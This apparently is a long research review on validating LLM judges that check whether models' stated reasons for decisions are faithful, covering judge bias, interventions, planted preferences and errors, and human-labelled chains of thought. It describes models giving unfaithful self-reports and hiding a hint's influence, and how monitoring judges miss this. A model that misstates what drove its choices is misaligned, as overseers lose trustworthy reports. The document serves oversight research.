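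Some of the self-report's instability is also justified. The model chose different options in 26.7% of pairs, and a factor that favours one option can't favour the other, so the reported factor should change too. If it always does, all the matching self-reports come from the 73.3% of pairs where the choice stayed the same, and self-reports match in about 85% of those pairs (0.624 / 0.733). The judge's question doesn't depend on what the model chose, so a changed choice is no reason for the judge to name a different factor. Its higher repeatability is therefore weak evidence that it identifies reasons more consistently.

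The figures also combine two sources of variation. A judge's answers can differ because of random sampling, even when the prompt is identical, or because the drugs' labels are swapped or the factors appear in a different order. The second source is more worrying because labels and order shouldn't matter. A researcher could separate the two by comparing pairs from the same version of a problem with pairs from different versions.

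In the six-factor hospital theme, one of the two judges was less repeatable than the self-report:

| Model (non-thinking) | Self-reports match | Judge's drivers match | Most common self-report is right | Judge's most common driver is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.5% | 54.1% | 51.0% | 34.0% |

Qwen's judge was less stable than the model only in the factor it named as the driver. Its choices matched in 86.7% of pairs, about the same as the model's own choices (86.1%). GPT-5-mini's judge is a clearer example of why repeatability doesn't ensure accuracy. Its choices matched in 94.6% of pairs, and its drivers matched more often than the model's self-reports did, but its most common driver was right less often than the most common self-report. These comparisons cover only 100 problems per model, so the differences in accuracy could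 be partly due to chance.

### What averaging can fix

The obvious response to an unstable score is to ask several times and take the average. This works for random variation but does nothing about an error that every answer shares. If a judge's scores are off by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the mean of n independent scores is:

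b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose a safety score of 0.9 would reflect the model's behaviour, but the judge's scores centre on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single score has a typical error (the square root of the formula) of about 0.22. Averaging 12 scores reduces it to about 0.20, where it stays even with a thousand. The average is then very stable, so the researcher may trust it more even though it is still about 0.2 too low.

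Majority voting can make a judge less accurate. If a judge names the right driver in 40% of its answers and the same wrong factor in the other 60%, a vote over many answers is almost always wrong. Something like this may have happened to Qwen's judge on the hospital theme. Its individual answers named the inferred driver 43.3% of the time, but its most common answer did so for only 34.0% of problems, although the interval for the second figure runs from 25% to 43%.

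Scoring the same explanation repeatedly shows how noisy a judge is. If the judge gives it a 2 on one run and a 5 on the next, a researcher shouldn't read much into either score. But repeated scoring can't show whether stable scores are correct.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

A second judge can catch an error that the first one makes every time, provided it doesn't make the same error. A study of self-explanations by Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, gives good reason not to assume this. They examined how explanations change under quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. They had 48 people rate explanations from Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale, then had LLM judges rate the same examples.

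The explanations were for the models' answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Some were ordinary written reasons, and others were counterfactual examples, in which the model edits the input to show what would have changed its answer.

The human raters agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which is like kappa but handles more than two raters) of 0.71 for the written reasons and 0.64 for the counterfactuals. The LLM judges also generally agreed with each other, with an overall kappa above 0.69 for coherence. But the correlations between the LLM judges' scores and the human raters' scores were weak, sometimes negative, and never statistically significant. The mismatch was worst for the counterfactuals.

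Since the human raters agreed with one another, careless rating is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences caused by quantization were too subtle, so the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, the judges agreed because they relied on the same features. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison used only 30 sampled inputs, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

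The study shows that judges can agree closely with each other without tracking even the human ratings they were supposed to replace. Because those ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, the study doesn't show that the judges were wrong about what drove the answers.

Disagreement between judges also needs careful interpretation. Young's classifiers, for example, disagreed largely because they applied different definitions. Agreement is informative only if the judges answer the same question and have different weaknesses, but several known weaknesses are common to many models.

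### Plausible explanations lower the bar

A judge that rates explanations is supposed to use them as evidence, but reading an explanation can also make the judge more willing to accept whatever it supports. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this effect in 14 models that can read images and text. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The researchers then added an explanation that supported the answer and changed nothing else.

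The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The explanations were plain justifications, chains of thought, or arguments written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. These are the average rejection rates:

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

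With any kind of explanation, the judges accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so looking at accuracy alone would miss most of the effect.

There are two ways an explanation could make a judge reject fewer wrong answers. It could make wrong answers harder to tell from right ones, which is a loss of discrimination. Or the judge could see the difference as well as before but demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything, which is a shift in threshold. Cai and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory:

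d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R is the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it is more willing to accept answers.

The average rates in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications, so discrimination hardly changes. The threshold c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues got similar results when they calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them. The average c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, while d′ showed no clear average change.

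These d′ values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.67, under the usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal variance. The judges were therefore poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in both conditions, and the explanations mainly changed how many answers the judges accepted.

Extra text made the judges more willing to accept an answer only when it supported that specific answer. Generic filler made them slightly less willing, and a chain of thought taken from a different question made them much less willing. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the drop in rejections, and plain justifications reduced rejections as much on average as deliberate persuasion.

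The effect varied a lot between judges. When open models saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points. The drop was 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers. Luna seems to have used the explanations well, since it also rejected fewer right answers, but it showed the bias on a separate dataset.

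These judges were checking answers to questions about images, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for explanations of decisions. It could be larger, because these judges could check an answer against the image, whereas a judge that sees a drug choice and the self-report "safety" has no comparable evidence about what drove the choice.

If the effect carries over, it will inflate estimates of how often a model's stated reasons are true. For example, if half of a model's self-reports are false and a judge accepts true and false ones at the average rates in the table, it would accept 67% of all self-reports at the no-explanation rates and 79% at the plain-justification rates. The effect would also make it unfair to compare two equally faithful models if one gave coherent reasons specific to the case and the other gave vague ones.

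A shift in threshold is easier to correct than a loss of discrimination. If researchers have some explanations that are known to be true or false, they can use them to set a stricter pass mark that lets fewer false ones through. But this only works if the judge's scale is fine enough. When a plausible explanation was added, judges changed their rating to "definitely correct" for 23% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 7% when filler text was added. Those answers then had the top rating on a four-point scale, so no stricter pass mark could exclude them.

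Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judge to be cautious and having it solve the question before assessing the answer. Both gave limited protection, and the amount depended on the model. For self-reports, a judge that solves first would have to name what drove the decision before reading the model's reason, much as a factor-scoring judge does. Since a factor-scoring judge often names the wrong driver, its answer would be a fairly weak defence against a plausible explanation.

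### Labels change the verdict, and the judge finds reasons

Judges can also respond to information that has nothing to do with the text they are judging. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries to compare. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so there was usually little to choose between them. (Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.)

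The researchers first showed the pairs without labels. They then labelled one summary as the work of an LLM and the other as the output of a traditional summarisation method. In a third condition, they used placebo badges that looked credible but carried no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred the summary that got the LLM label, out of 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | No labels | LLM label | Placebo badge |
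|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

Three of the judges went from a nearly even split to choosing the labelled summary every time. Even the placebo badges caused large swings, though Qwen's was in the opposite direction.

The design partly explains the size of these swings, because a slight preference can decide every comparison when two summaries are almost equally good. The experiment shows that the judges use the label, but the label might rarely make a clearly worse summary win. The study also has no confidence intervals, and its judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to current frontier models.

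The judges' written reasons also shifted towards the labels, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues used an automatic text comparison to test whether the reasons in these cases had become more favourable to the labelled side. This happened in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in at most 10% for the other three judges.

In another test, one of the two summaries was padded with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring the longer summary rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points, but 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. For example, a judge might praise a repetitive summary as more detailed. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had a similar effect.

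A judge's rationale is a poor test of whether an irrelevant cue affected its score, because the rationale is itself a self-report and can be plausible but unfaithful. If a judge rates a model's explanation 5 out of 5 and praises its careful reasoning, the researcher still doesn't know whether the score was due to that reasoning or to the name of a respected model.

This experiment also concerned summaries, but checks on stated reasons contain similar cues. A prompt might name the model that wrote an explanation or mention that the model's decision was correct. The judge could then rate that explanation as more truthful than an equally faithful one. The simplest precaution is to remove such details from the prompt. Where that isn't possible, a researcher can swap the details while keeping the explanations the same, and see whether the scores change.

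Tapwal and colleagues tested two changes to the judge's instructions. One, a structured prompt, told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before reaching a verdict. Without labels, judges given this prompt recognised 71% to 84% of the pairs as ties, while the basic prompt never produced a tie. Adding labels eliminated most of those ties. Gemma's fell from 840 to 215, and 680 of its verdicts went to the summary with the LLM label. For every judge, the label shifted more verdicts toward the summary that carried it under the structured prompt than under the basic one.

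The other method, called Proof-Before-Preference, worked much better. It goes like this:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving scores or a verdict.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict.

With this method, the label moved at most 1% of verdicts towards the favoured summary. The judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and their verdicts changed very little when labels were added.

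Ties were usually the right answer here, so this is a good result. But a judge that called everything a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and near-identical pairs can't show whether a judge using the method can still recognise a real difference. With self-reports, a judge can also quote the passage where a model says that safety mattered, but that proves only that the model said so. Locked notes would therefore help most when the judge can also quote evidence about behaviour, such as the model's choices after occlusion.

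### Favouring its own family

Researchers often use a judge from the same family as the model they are checking, so it matters whether judges favour text written by themselves or related models. A high score for its own text doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because the text may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, accounted for this by comparing the judges' scores with human ratings of the same text.

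They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, which were a mix of open questions and summarisation tasks. All nine models also acted as judges. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the researchers fitted a regression that can be simplified to:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the judge wrote it) + f (if a relative wrote it)

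The term a accounts for a judge that scores all answers high, and b for how closely its scores follow the human ones. The term g is how much a judge raises the scores of its own answers, and f is how much it raises those of other models in its family. In one of the study's simulated examples, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one another model wrote.

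The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers roughly 0.02 higher than the human ratings justified, on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That was still about the size of the gap between the two models, so it could change which one scored higher. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

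Judges don't always favour their own answers. Llama 3 8B marked its own down, especially for faithfulness, which in this study means sticking to the source text, not reporting what caused a decision. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias towards their own answers. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's scores for its own explanations are too high.

Nobody has established why some judges have this preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges gave higher scores to text that is more predictable to a language model, and a model's own writing would tend to be predictable to it. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, because controlling for it left the estimates almost unchanged. But if a judge and the human raters prefer different styles, the regression could count some of that difference as favouritism.

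This study also tested general answers and summaries. If a judge rating stated reasons had the same bias, it would slightly overrate self-reports from models in its own family, which matters mostly when two models have similar scores. A shift of 0.02 is minor compared with the effect of plausible text.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias and subtracting it from the scores, though they didn't test how well this works. Doing this for self-reports would require reference scores for how faithful the explanations are, which human ratings can't provide. Subtracting 0.02 from every score that a judge gives to its own model would make the comparison with other models fairer, but it wouldn't help anyone find that model's false self-reports, because all its self-reports would stay in the same order.

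Their other suggestion, for cases without human ratings, is a panel of judges from several families. A panel should dilute any one family's favouritism, but errors that the judges share will remain. If the judges' errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging k judges leaves this share of the error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the right-or-wrong errors of three frontier judges. At that correlation, a panel of three would still have 71% of a single judge's error variance, and even an unlimited number of judges couldn't reduce it below 56%. If every judge on the panel is too easily convinced by a plausible explanation, the average score will be too high, however many model families the panel includes.

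## What should a judge be validated against?

Judges that share an error will agree with each other, so adding more judges can't reveal it. Researchers need a reference other than more judges, though no reference is perfect for claims about what drove a decision. Freedman and Toni used a behavioural model fitted to past choices. Other researchers change the input and see whether the output changes, train known preferences into a model, insert errors into written reasoning, or ask people to label explanations. These methods measure different things, so a judge can pass one test and fail another.

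### Changing a factor, or keeping only that factor

"Safety drove the choice" can mean that the model would have chosen differently if safety had been different. It can also mean that safety was enough for the choice by itself. *Necessary or Sufficient?* gives each meaning its own score. A factor is *necessary* if changing it changes the output, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the other information preserves the output:

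Necessity of f = (runs in which M(x₋f) ≠ y) / n

Sufficiency of f = (runs in which M(x₊f) = y) / n

Here M is the model, x is the original input and y is the original output. The input x₋f is x with only factor f changed, and x₊f is x with f kept and the other factors removed or masked. The number of valid runs, n, is at most three. If changing a client's age changes the recommended financial advisor in two of three runs, age has a necessity of 0.67.

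The scores can be far apart when a choice has two good reasons. In the earlier pair where drug B was one level better on both efficacy and safety and tied on the rest, neutralising either factor left B ahead. If the model always picks the drug with the higher total, it would still pick B, so both factors have a necessity of 0 even though nothing else could have driven the choice.

If drug A is also two levels better on durability and one level better on adherence, B still wins with the same coefficients (1.6 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety, 0.7 for durability and 0.5 for adherence), but only because it is better on both efficacy and safety. Without its efficacy advantage it would lose 1.2 to 1.9, and without its safety advantage it would lose 1.6 to 1.9.

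| Drug A's advantages | B's total | A's total | Necessity of efficacy and of safety | Sufficiency of efficacy and of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Durability and adherence | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |

The model gives safety the same weight in both rows. The necessity of safety went from 0 to 1 only because the decision got closer. If a judge says that safety had no influence, the necessity test would mark it right in the first row and wrong in the second. (The housing denial in the recourse study is like the first row, because it had two sufficient reasons and neither was necessary.)

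Sufficiency isn't much help in this example. Once the other factors are tied, any remaining advantage decides the choice, however little weight the model gives it. The score is more informative when the model has many options to choose from.

### How stated rankings compare with the two scores

*Necessary or Sufficient?* applied both scores to two tasks, with 100 synthetic cases each. In one, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, given 18 features of the client such as age and investible assets. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt was an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, such as profanity or an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules. The model also ranked the three factors that had most influenced its output.

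Four of the study's eight models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

To measure necessity in the advisor task, the researchers replaced one client feature with the most different valid value. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature and marked the other 17 as unknown. In the prompt task, they deleted either one risky passage or all the others.

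| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ranking against necessity (mean correlation) | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Stated ranking against sufficiency (mean correlation) | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Necessity against sufficiency (range across models) | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

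The stated rankings don't match the necessity or sufficiency scores very well, but in the advisor task those two scores also don't match each other. A judge that ranked the factors perfectly by necessity would get a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35 with sufficiency. The prompt made this worse because it required the models to consider both criteria and then give a single ranking, which can't fully satisfy both when they disagree.

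The choice of criterion also affects which model looks more faithful. On advisor choice, Claude Sonnet 5 scores higher than GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort on necessity (0.571 against 0.428) but lower on sufficiency (0.273 against 0.515). A ranking of judges could similarly reverse depending on which criterion they are validated against.

The figures for unnamed factors overstate the problem. In the advisor task, the strongest of 15 unnamed features is compared with the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs, so an unnamed feature will sometimes score higher by chance. The three named features had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The models therefore named features about as influential as the strongest ones they left out, though often not the top three.

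More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. With reasoning off, in 76% of advisor cases it left out a feature with higher sufficiency than one it named. At high effort, that fell to 40%. The correlation between its ranking of the named factors and their necessity rose from 0.194 with reasoning off to 0.452 at medium effort, but fell to 0.353 at high effort.

The study tested self-reports and had no separate judge, but one of its results suggests a mistake that judges could also make. In the prompt task, the models named jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings by both measures. The researchers suggest that the models may emphasise the category that seems most critical. A judge asked which risk matters most could easily do the same, and it would then agree with the self-report because of this shared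 bias.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention shows what the model actually does when a factor changes, which is a big advantage over reading an explanation. But the result also depends on how researchers change the factor. In a check on two Claude models, the risk rating changed 70.6% of the time when they replaced the top-ranked risky passage with one from a contrasting category, and still changed 31.1% of the time when they used another passage from the same category.

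The second figure makes the necessity score harder to interpret. The kind of risk hadn't changed, so much of that 31.1% probably reflects sensitivity to wording or to small differences in severity. The figures for the second and third factors were almost the same (33.1% and 30.7%). A factor with a necessity of 0.3 might therefore have no real influence as a category. Researchers can guard against this by also measuring how often a harmless rewording changes the output, and looking for factors whose necessity clearly exceeds that rate.

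The sufficiency test has a different problem. It blanks out 17 features at once, even though the researchers avoided blanking out features in their main necessity test because missing information might itself affect the recommendation. A profile that gives only a client's age is unusual, and the advisor a model recommends for that client may tell us little about how the model uses age in a full profile.

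Interventions are harder still when the input is ordinary text, because nobody has listed the factors in advance. Matton and colleagues' method works with *concepts*, such as a job candidate's gender or a patient's symptoms. It identifies the concepts in a question, swaps or removes each one, and measures how much the answers change. It then correlates those effects with how important each concept appears to be in the model's explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations emphasise the concepts in line with their effects, and −1 means the opposite.

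*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used this method on three models, running every original and altered question 25 times. On 20 medical exam questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.169 for GPT-4.1-mini (92% accuracy), 0.217 for Llama 70B (78%) and 0.286 for Llama 8B (44%). The paper concludes that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises, but I don't think the data can support this. With so few questions, the 90% interval runs from −0.112 to 0.470 for GPT-4.1-mini and from −0.01 to 0.585 for Llama 8B, so the order could easily be chance.

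The method also relies on LLMs to identify the concepts and rate how important an explanation makes each one seem. McMillan and colleagues warn that these steps can be inconsistent and prone to hallucination. They found that models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) scored lower, and suggest this may partly be because their longer, more confusing explanations made the LLM-based evaluation noisier. If so, a low score could reflect a misreading by the evaluator. A researcher who validates a judge against these scores is partly comparing one LLM's reading with another's, so it would help to have people check a sample of the concept lists and importance ratings.

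### Training the drivers into a model

With interventions, a researcher has to work out what a model's preferences are. Plunkett and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to make choices for fictional characters using preferences the researchers had set themselves. They drew each preference's weight at random from −100 to +100, so a character was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

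For the self-reports, each model was shown ten new pairs per character and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without being allowed to state a choice. The model made its choices and its reports in separate contexts, so it couldn't infer its preferences from its own choices.

Random weights could also show whether a judge relies on common sense. If a fine-tuned model scored the attributes in line with a character's weights, it would have to be using something it learned in training. If its scores were accurate for drugs but not for random weights, its accuracy would more likely come from general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues collected only self-reports, so their results don't show how well a factor-scoring judge would do.

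Training made the models' self-reports much more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights inferred from its choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 0.50 to 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

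The training also helped with preferences nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. However, the true preferences are unknown here, so the only reference is a regression on the model's choices. Common sense can also raise the correlation again, because a model may both choose and report according to what people usually like.

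Even planted weights are only an approximate ground truth, because the models learned them imperfectly. More worryingly, planted preferences may be unusually easy to report. Plunkett and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to use certain weights may also have made it tend to report those weights without examining its own decisions. A model's ordinary preference for efficacy over safety comes from very different training, and the model may have no similar tendency to report it.

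A high score on planted weights therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on natural ones. A judge that scores low on random planted weights could also still be useful where common sense is a good guide. Planted hints have a similar limit, since a professor's opinion inserted into a prompt isn't much like a trade-off between two drugs.

### Putting errors into sound reasoning

Researchers can also plant a fault in the explanation and see whether a judge finds it. *C2-Faith* started with 450 solutions to maths problems in which human labellers had approved every step. In each solution, an LLM rewrote one step near the middle so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by flipping an inequality. Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw a step and the ones before it and decided whether it followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to find the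 faulty step, if there was one. The researchers also gave the judges the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Faulty step located exactly in the full solution | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

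DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most faulty steps, but it also raises nearly three times as many false alarms as the other judges. A test that contained only faulty steps would have made it look like the best of the three.

False alarms are a bigger problem with full solutions. The judges flagged 88% to 94% of the faulty solutions, but also 40% to 55% of the perfect ones. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, o4-mini would flag about 94 of them and about 364 of the 900 perfect ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

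The judges mostly missed different errors, and the researchers estimate that several judges together could detect more than 98% of the errors. But if a flag from any one judge counts, the combined false-alarm rate for single steps would be at least 29.6%, which is DeepSeek's rate alone.

In the completeness test, the researchers deleted middle steps from solutions and had the judges rate the remaining text from 0 to 4. At the highest deletion level, a 13-step solution loses six of its eight middle steps. At that level, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.17, and each judge gave more than half of the solutions a 3 or a 4.

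That reference is weaker than the one for faulty steps. The researchers know which steps they deleted, but they had GPT-4.1 rate how much each deletion mattered after showing it the original solution. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges being tested. It didn't obviously benefit from this, since o4-mini's ratings were slightly closer to the reference on average. Nobody has compared the reference with human ratings.

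*C2-Faith* says the faulty steps lack "causality", meaning that they don't follow logically from what came before. But a step can follow logically without having any effect on the answer. For example, a model might explain choosing drug B by saying that B is safer, that fewer patients stop taking a safer drug, and that B will therefore give the better five-year outcome. The argument is sound, but if the model keeps choosing B when safety is neutral and switches to A when efficacy is neutral, the argument doesn't describe what drove the choice.

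A wrong step can also be faithful. A model might misread the table, conclude that drug A has low efficacy, and choose B for that reason. If it gives that reasoning in its explanation, a judge that checks logic should mark the step as wrong, even though it faithfully describes the decision.

The planted errors are an extreme case because they can't have influenced the answers. The researchers changed one step of a finished solution and left the rest, including the answer, unchanged. The benchmark therefore measures whether a judge can check an argument, not whether it can identify what drove an answer. A judge that can't check an argument probably shouldn't rate explanations.

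The results may also overstate how well judges perform on ordinary explanations. The steps where o4-mini caught errors had more mathematical symbols than the steps where it missed them, and a typical explanation of a drug choice has none.

### Human labels

People can label explanations that models wrote by themselves, without any planted fault. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts in LLM reasoning label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions. The experts went through three rounds:

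1. They each decided independently whether a chain was faithful and, if not, named the reason and the steps responsible.
2. They discussed disagreements and cases where they had little confidence.
3. They checked each other's labels against a refined list of warning signs, and discarded the cases they still couldn't agree on.

Final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But this was after two people had discussed the cases and discarded the unresolved ones, so it doesn't show how well independent experts would agree.

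Agreement also does not show that the labels are right. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was a skipped step (24% of the signs), followed by an explanation that focused on the chosen answer and neglected the alternatives (20%).

These signs are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't show what drove the answer. In one example, a model has to say what "coma" originally stood for. It explains that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and concludes, correctly, that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful because it seemed to overturn its earlier reasoning without explanation. I read it as a fairly ordinary argument that a word with a Greek root isn't an acronym. Either way, the text can't show whether the model used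 the argument or remembered the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings therefore applies to this benchmark too. The experts know much more about language models than a typical reader does, but they still judge faithfulness from the text.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods with the labels. An LLM judge that assessed the whole chain usually did best, with a kappa against the human labels of 0.30 to 0.67 on the logic and maths questions. But the judge's prompt defined unfaithfulness in almost the same terms as the experts' instructions, so the comparison mostly tests whether the judge applies the experts' rubric as they do. Methods that intervene, such as deleting steps to see whether the answer changes, don't use that definition, but the benchmark still counted them as wrong when they disagreed with the labels.

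They also report that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in stronger models, based on the judge's lower F1 score for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the two smaller open models. (F1 is high only when a method finds most unfaithful cases and raises few false alarms.) This may be partly an artefact, since F1 tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful cases to find. On maths, random guessing had an F1 of about 37 to 41 for the open models, but only 10 to 14 for the other two. The judge's agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, supports the claim on maths, but on logic it was highest for GPT-4o-mini.

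### Right answers, wrong answers and a labelling mix-up

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) re-examined this benchmark in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found an error in its documentation. The released data used four codes for the combinations of right or wrong answer and faithful or unfaithful reasoning, but the documentation swapped right and wrong answers. They established this by comparing the codes with the stored answers and by reproducing Shen and colleagues' published accuracy figures.

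The labels weren't affected, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. Until then, anyone who followed the documentation would have read the results for wrong answers as results for right ones.

The difference matters because most of the unfaithful labels belong to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues put the share at 69% (233 of 340), but it is 52% (204 of 389) in the counts Shen and colleagues published, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. If the share is 69%, a method can predict the labels quite well just by spotting wrong answers.

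To separate the two skills, Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how unfaithful each chain was from 0 to 100, without seeing the correct answer. They then calculated the AUROC for right and wrong answers separately. The table also includes a step-removal score, which measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when one step of its reasoning is missing. (They calculated that score on about half of the data.)

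| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 0.703 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Predicting the labels from whether the answer is correct, without using the reasoning, scores 0.703, so the judge's 0.782 is less impressive than it looks. The judge does have some ability to predict the labels, because it beats chance among correct answers and among wrong answers separately, where the answer key is no help. But it does worse on wrong answers, where an overseer would probably most want to know what went wrong.

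The experts' labels may partly reflect whether the answer was correct. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts could probably see whether an answer was right, and an expert who knows an answer is wrong may look harder for faults in the reasoning. A judge that does the same would match these labels better and so score higher in validation.

More strangely, the step-removal method scored below 0.5, which means it tends to get the distinction backwards. Answers depended more on the written steps in chains that the experts called *unfaithful* than in chains they called faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem will find the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model that is rationalising needs the written steps to keep its answer.

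A low step-removal score doesn't prove that the step played no part originally, because a capable model can make up for a missing step. The same problem arose in the drug choice with two good reasons, where neither reason was necessary because the other was enough.

The human labels and the step-removal scores often give opposite results, so they can't both be good measures of faithfulness here. Angdembay and colleagues give a good reason to distrust step removal, but that doesn't show the labels are right. If a researcher changes a factor and the output changes, that factor has at least some influence, whereas a skipped step is only a clue. To validate claims about what drove a decision, I would give more weight to interventions on the input than to either the labels or the step-removal scores.

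### The judge is needed where the tests are hardest to run

Each of these references is available only under certain conditions. To fit a behavioural model, a researcher needs thousands of similar choices that involve the same factors. To intervene, the researcher needs to know which factors to change and be able to rerun the model that made the decisions. Planting weights requires fine-tuning, and planting errors requires reasoning that somebody has already checked.

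When these conditions hold, a judge isn't really necessary. Freedman and Toni needed the inferred drivers to measure the judge's accuracy, but once they had the drivers, they no longer needed the judge's answer. A judge would be more useful in a case like an AI agent that closes a customer's account after reading 100 emails. Nobody has listed the possible factors, testing every email would be expensive, and the account may no longer be in a state where the agent could repeat the decision. These same problems make the judge's answer hard to check.

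Validation is therefore circular in practice. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy in cases where they can determine what drove the model's decision without the judge, then rely on the judge in cases where they can't. This is justified only if the judge is about as accurate in both kinds of cases.

There is some evidence that results on artificial cases don't transfer. Angdembay and colleagues produced unfaithful reasoning in two ways. First, they gave models the correct answer to a maths problem and told them to justify it. Second, they hinted at the correct answer to problems a model had got wrong, and kept the cases where it switched to it without mentioning the hint. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell each kind of unfaithful reasoning from genuine solutions.

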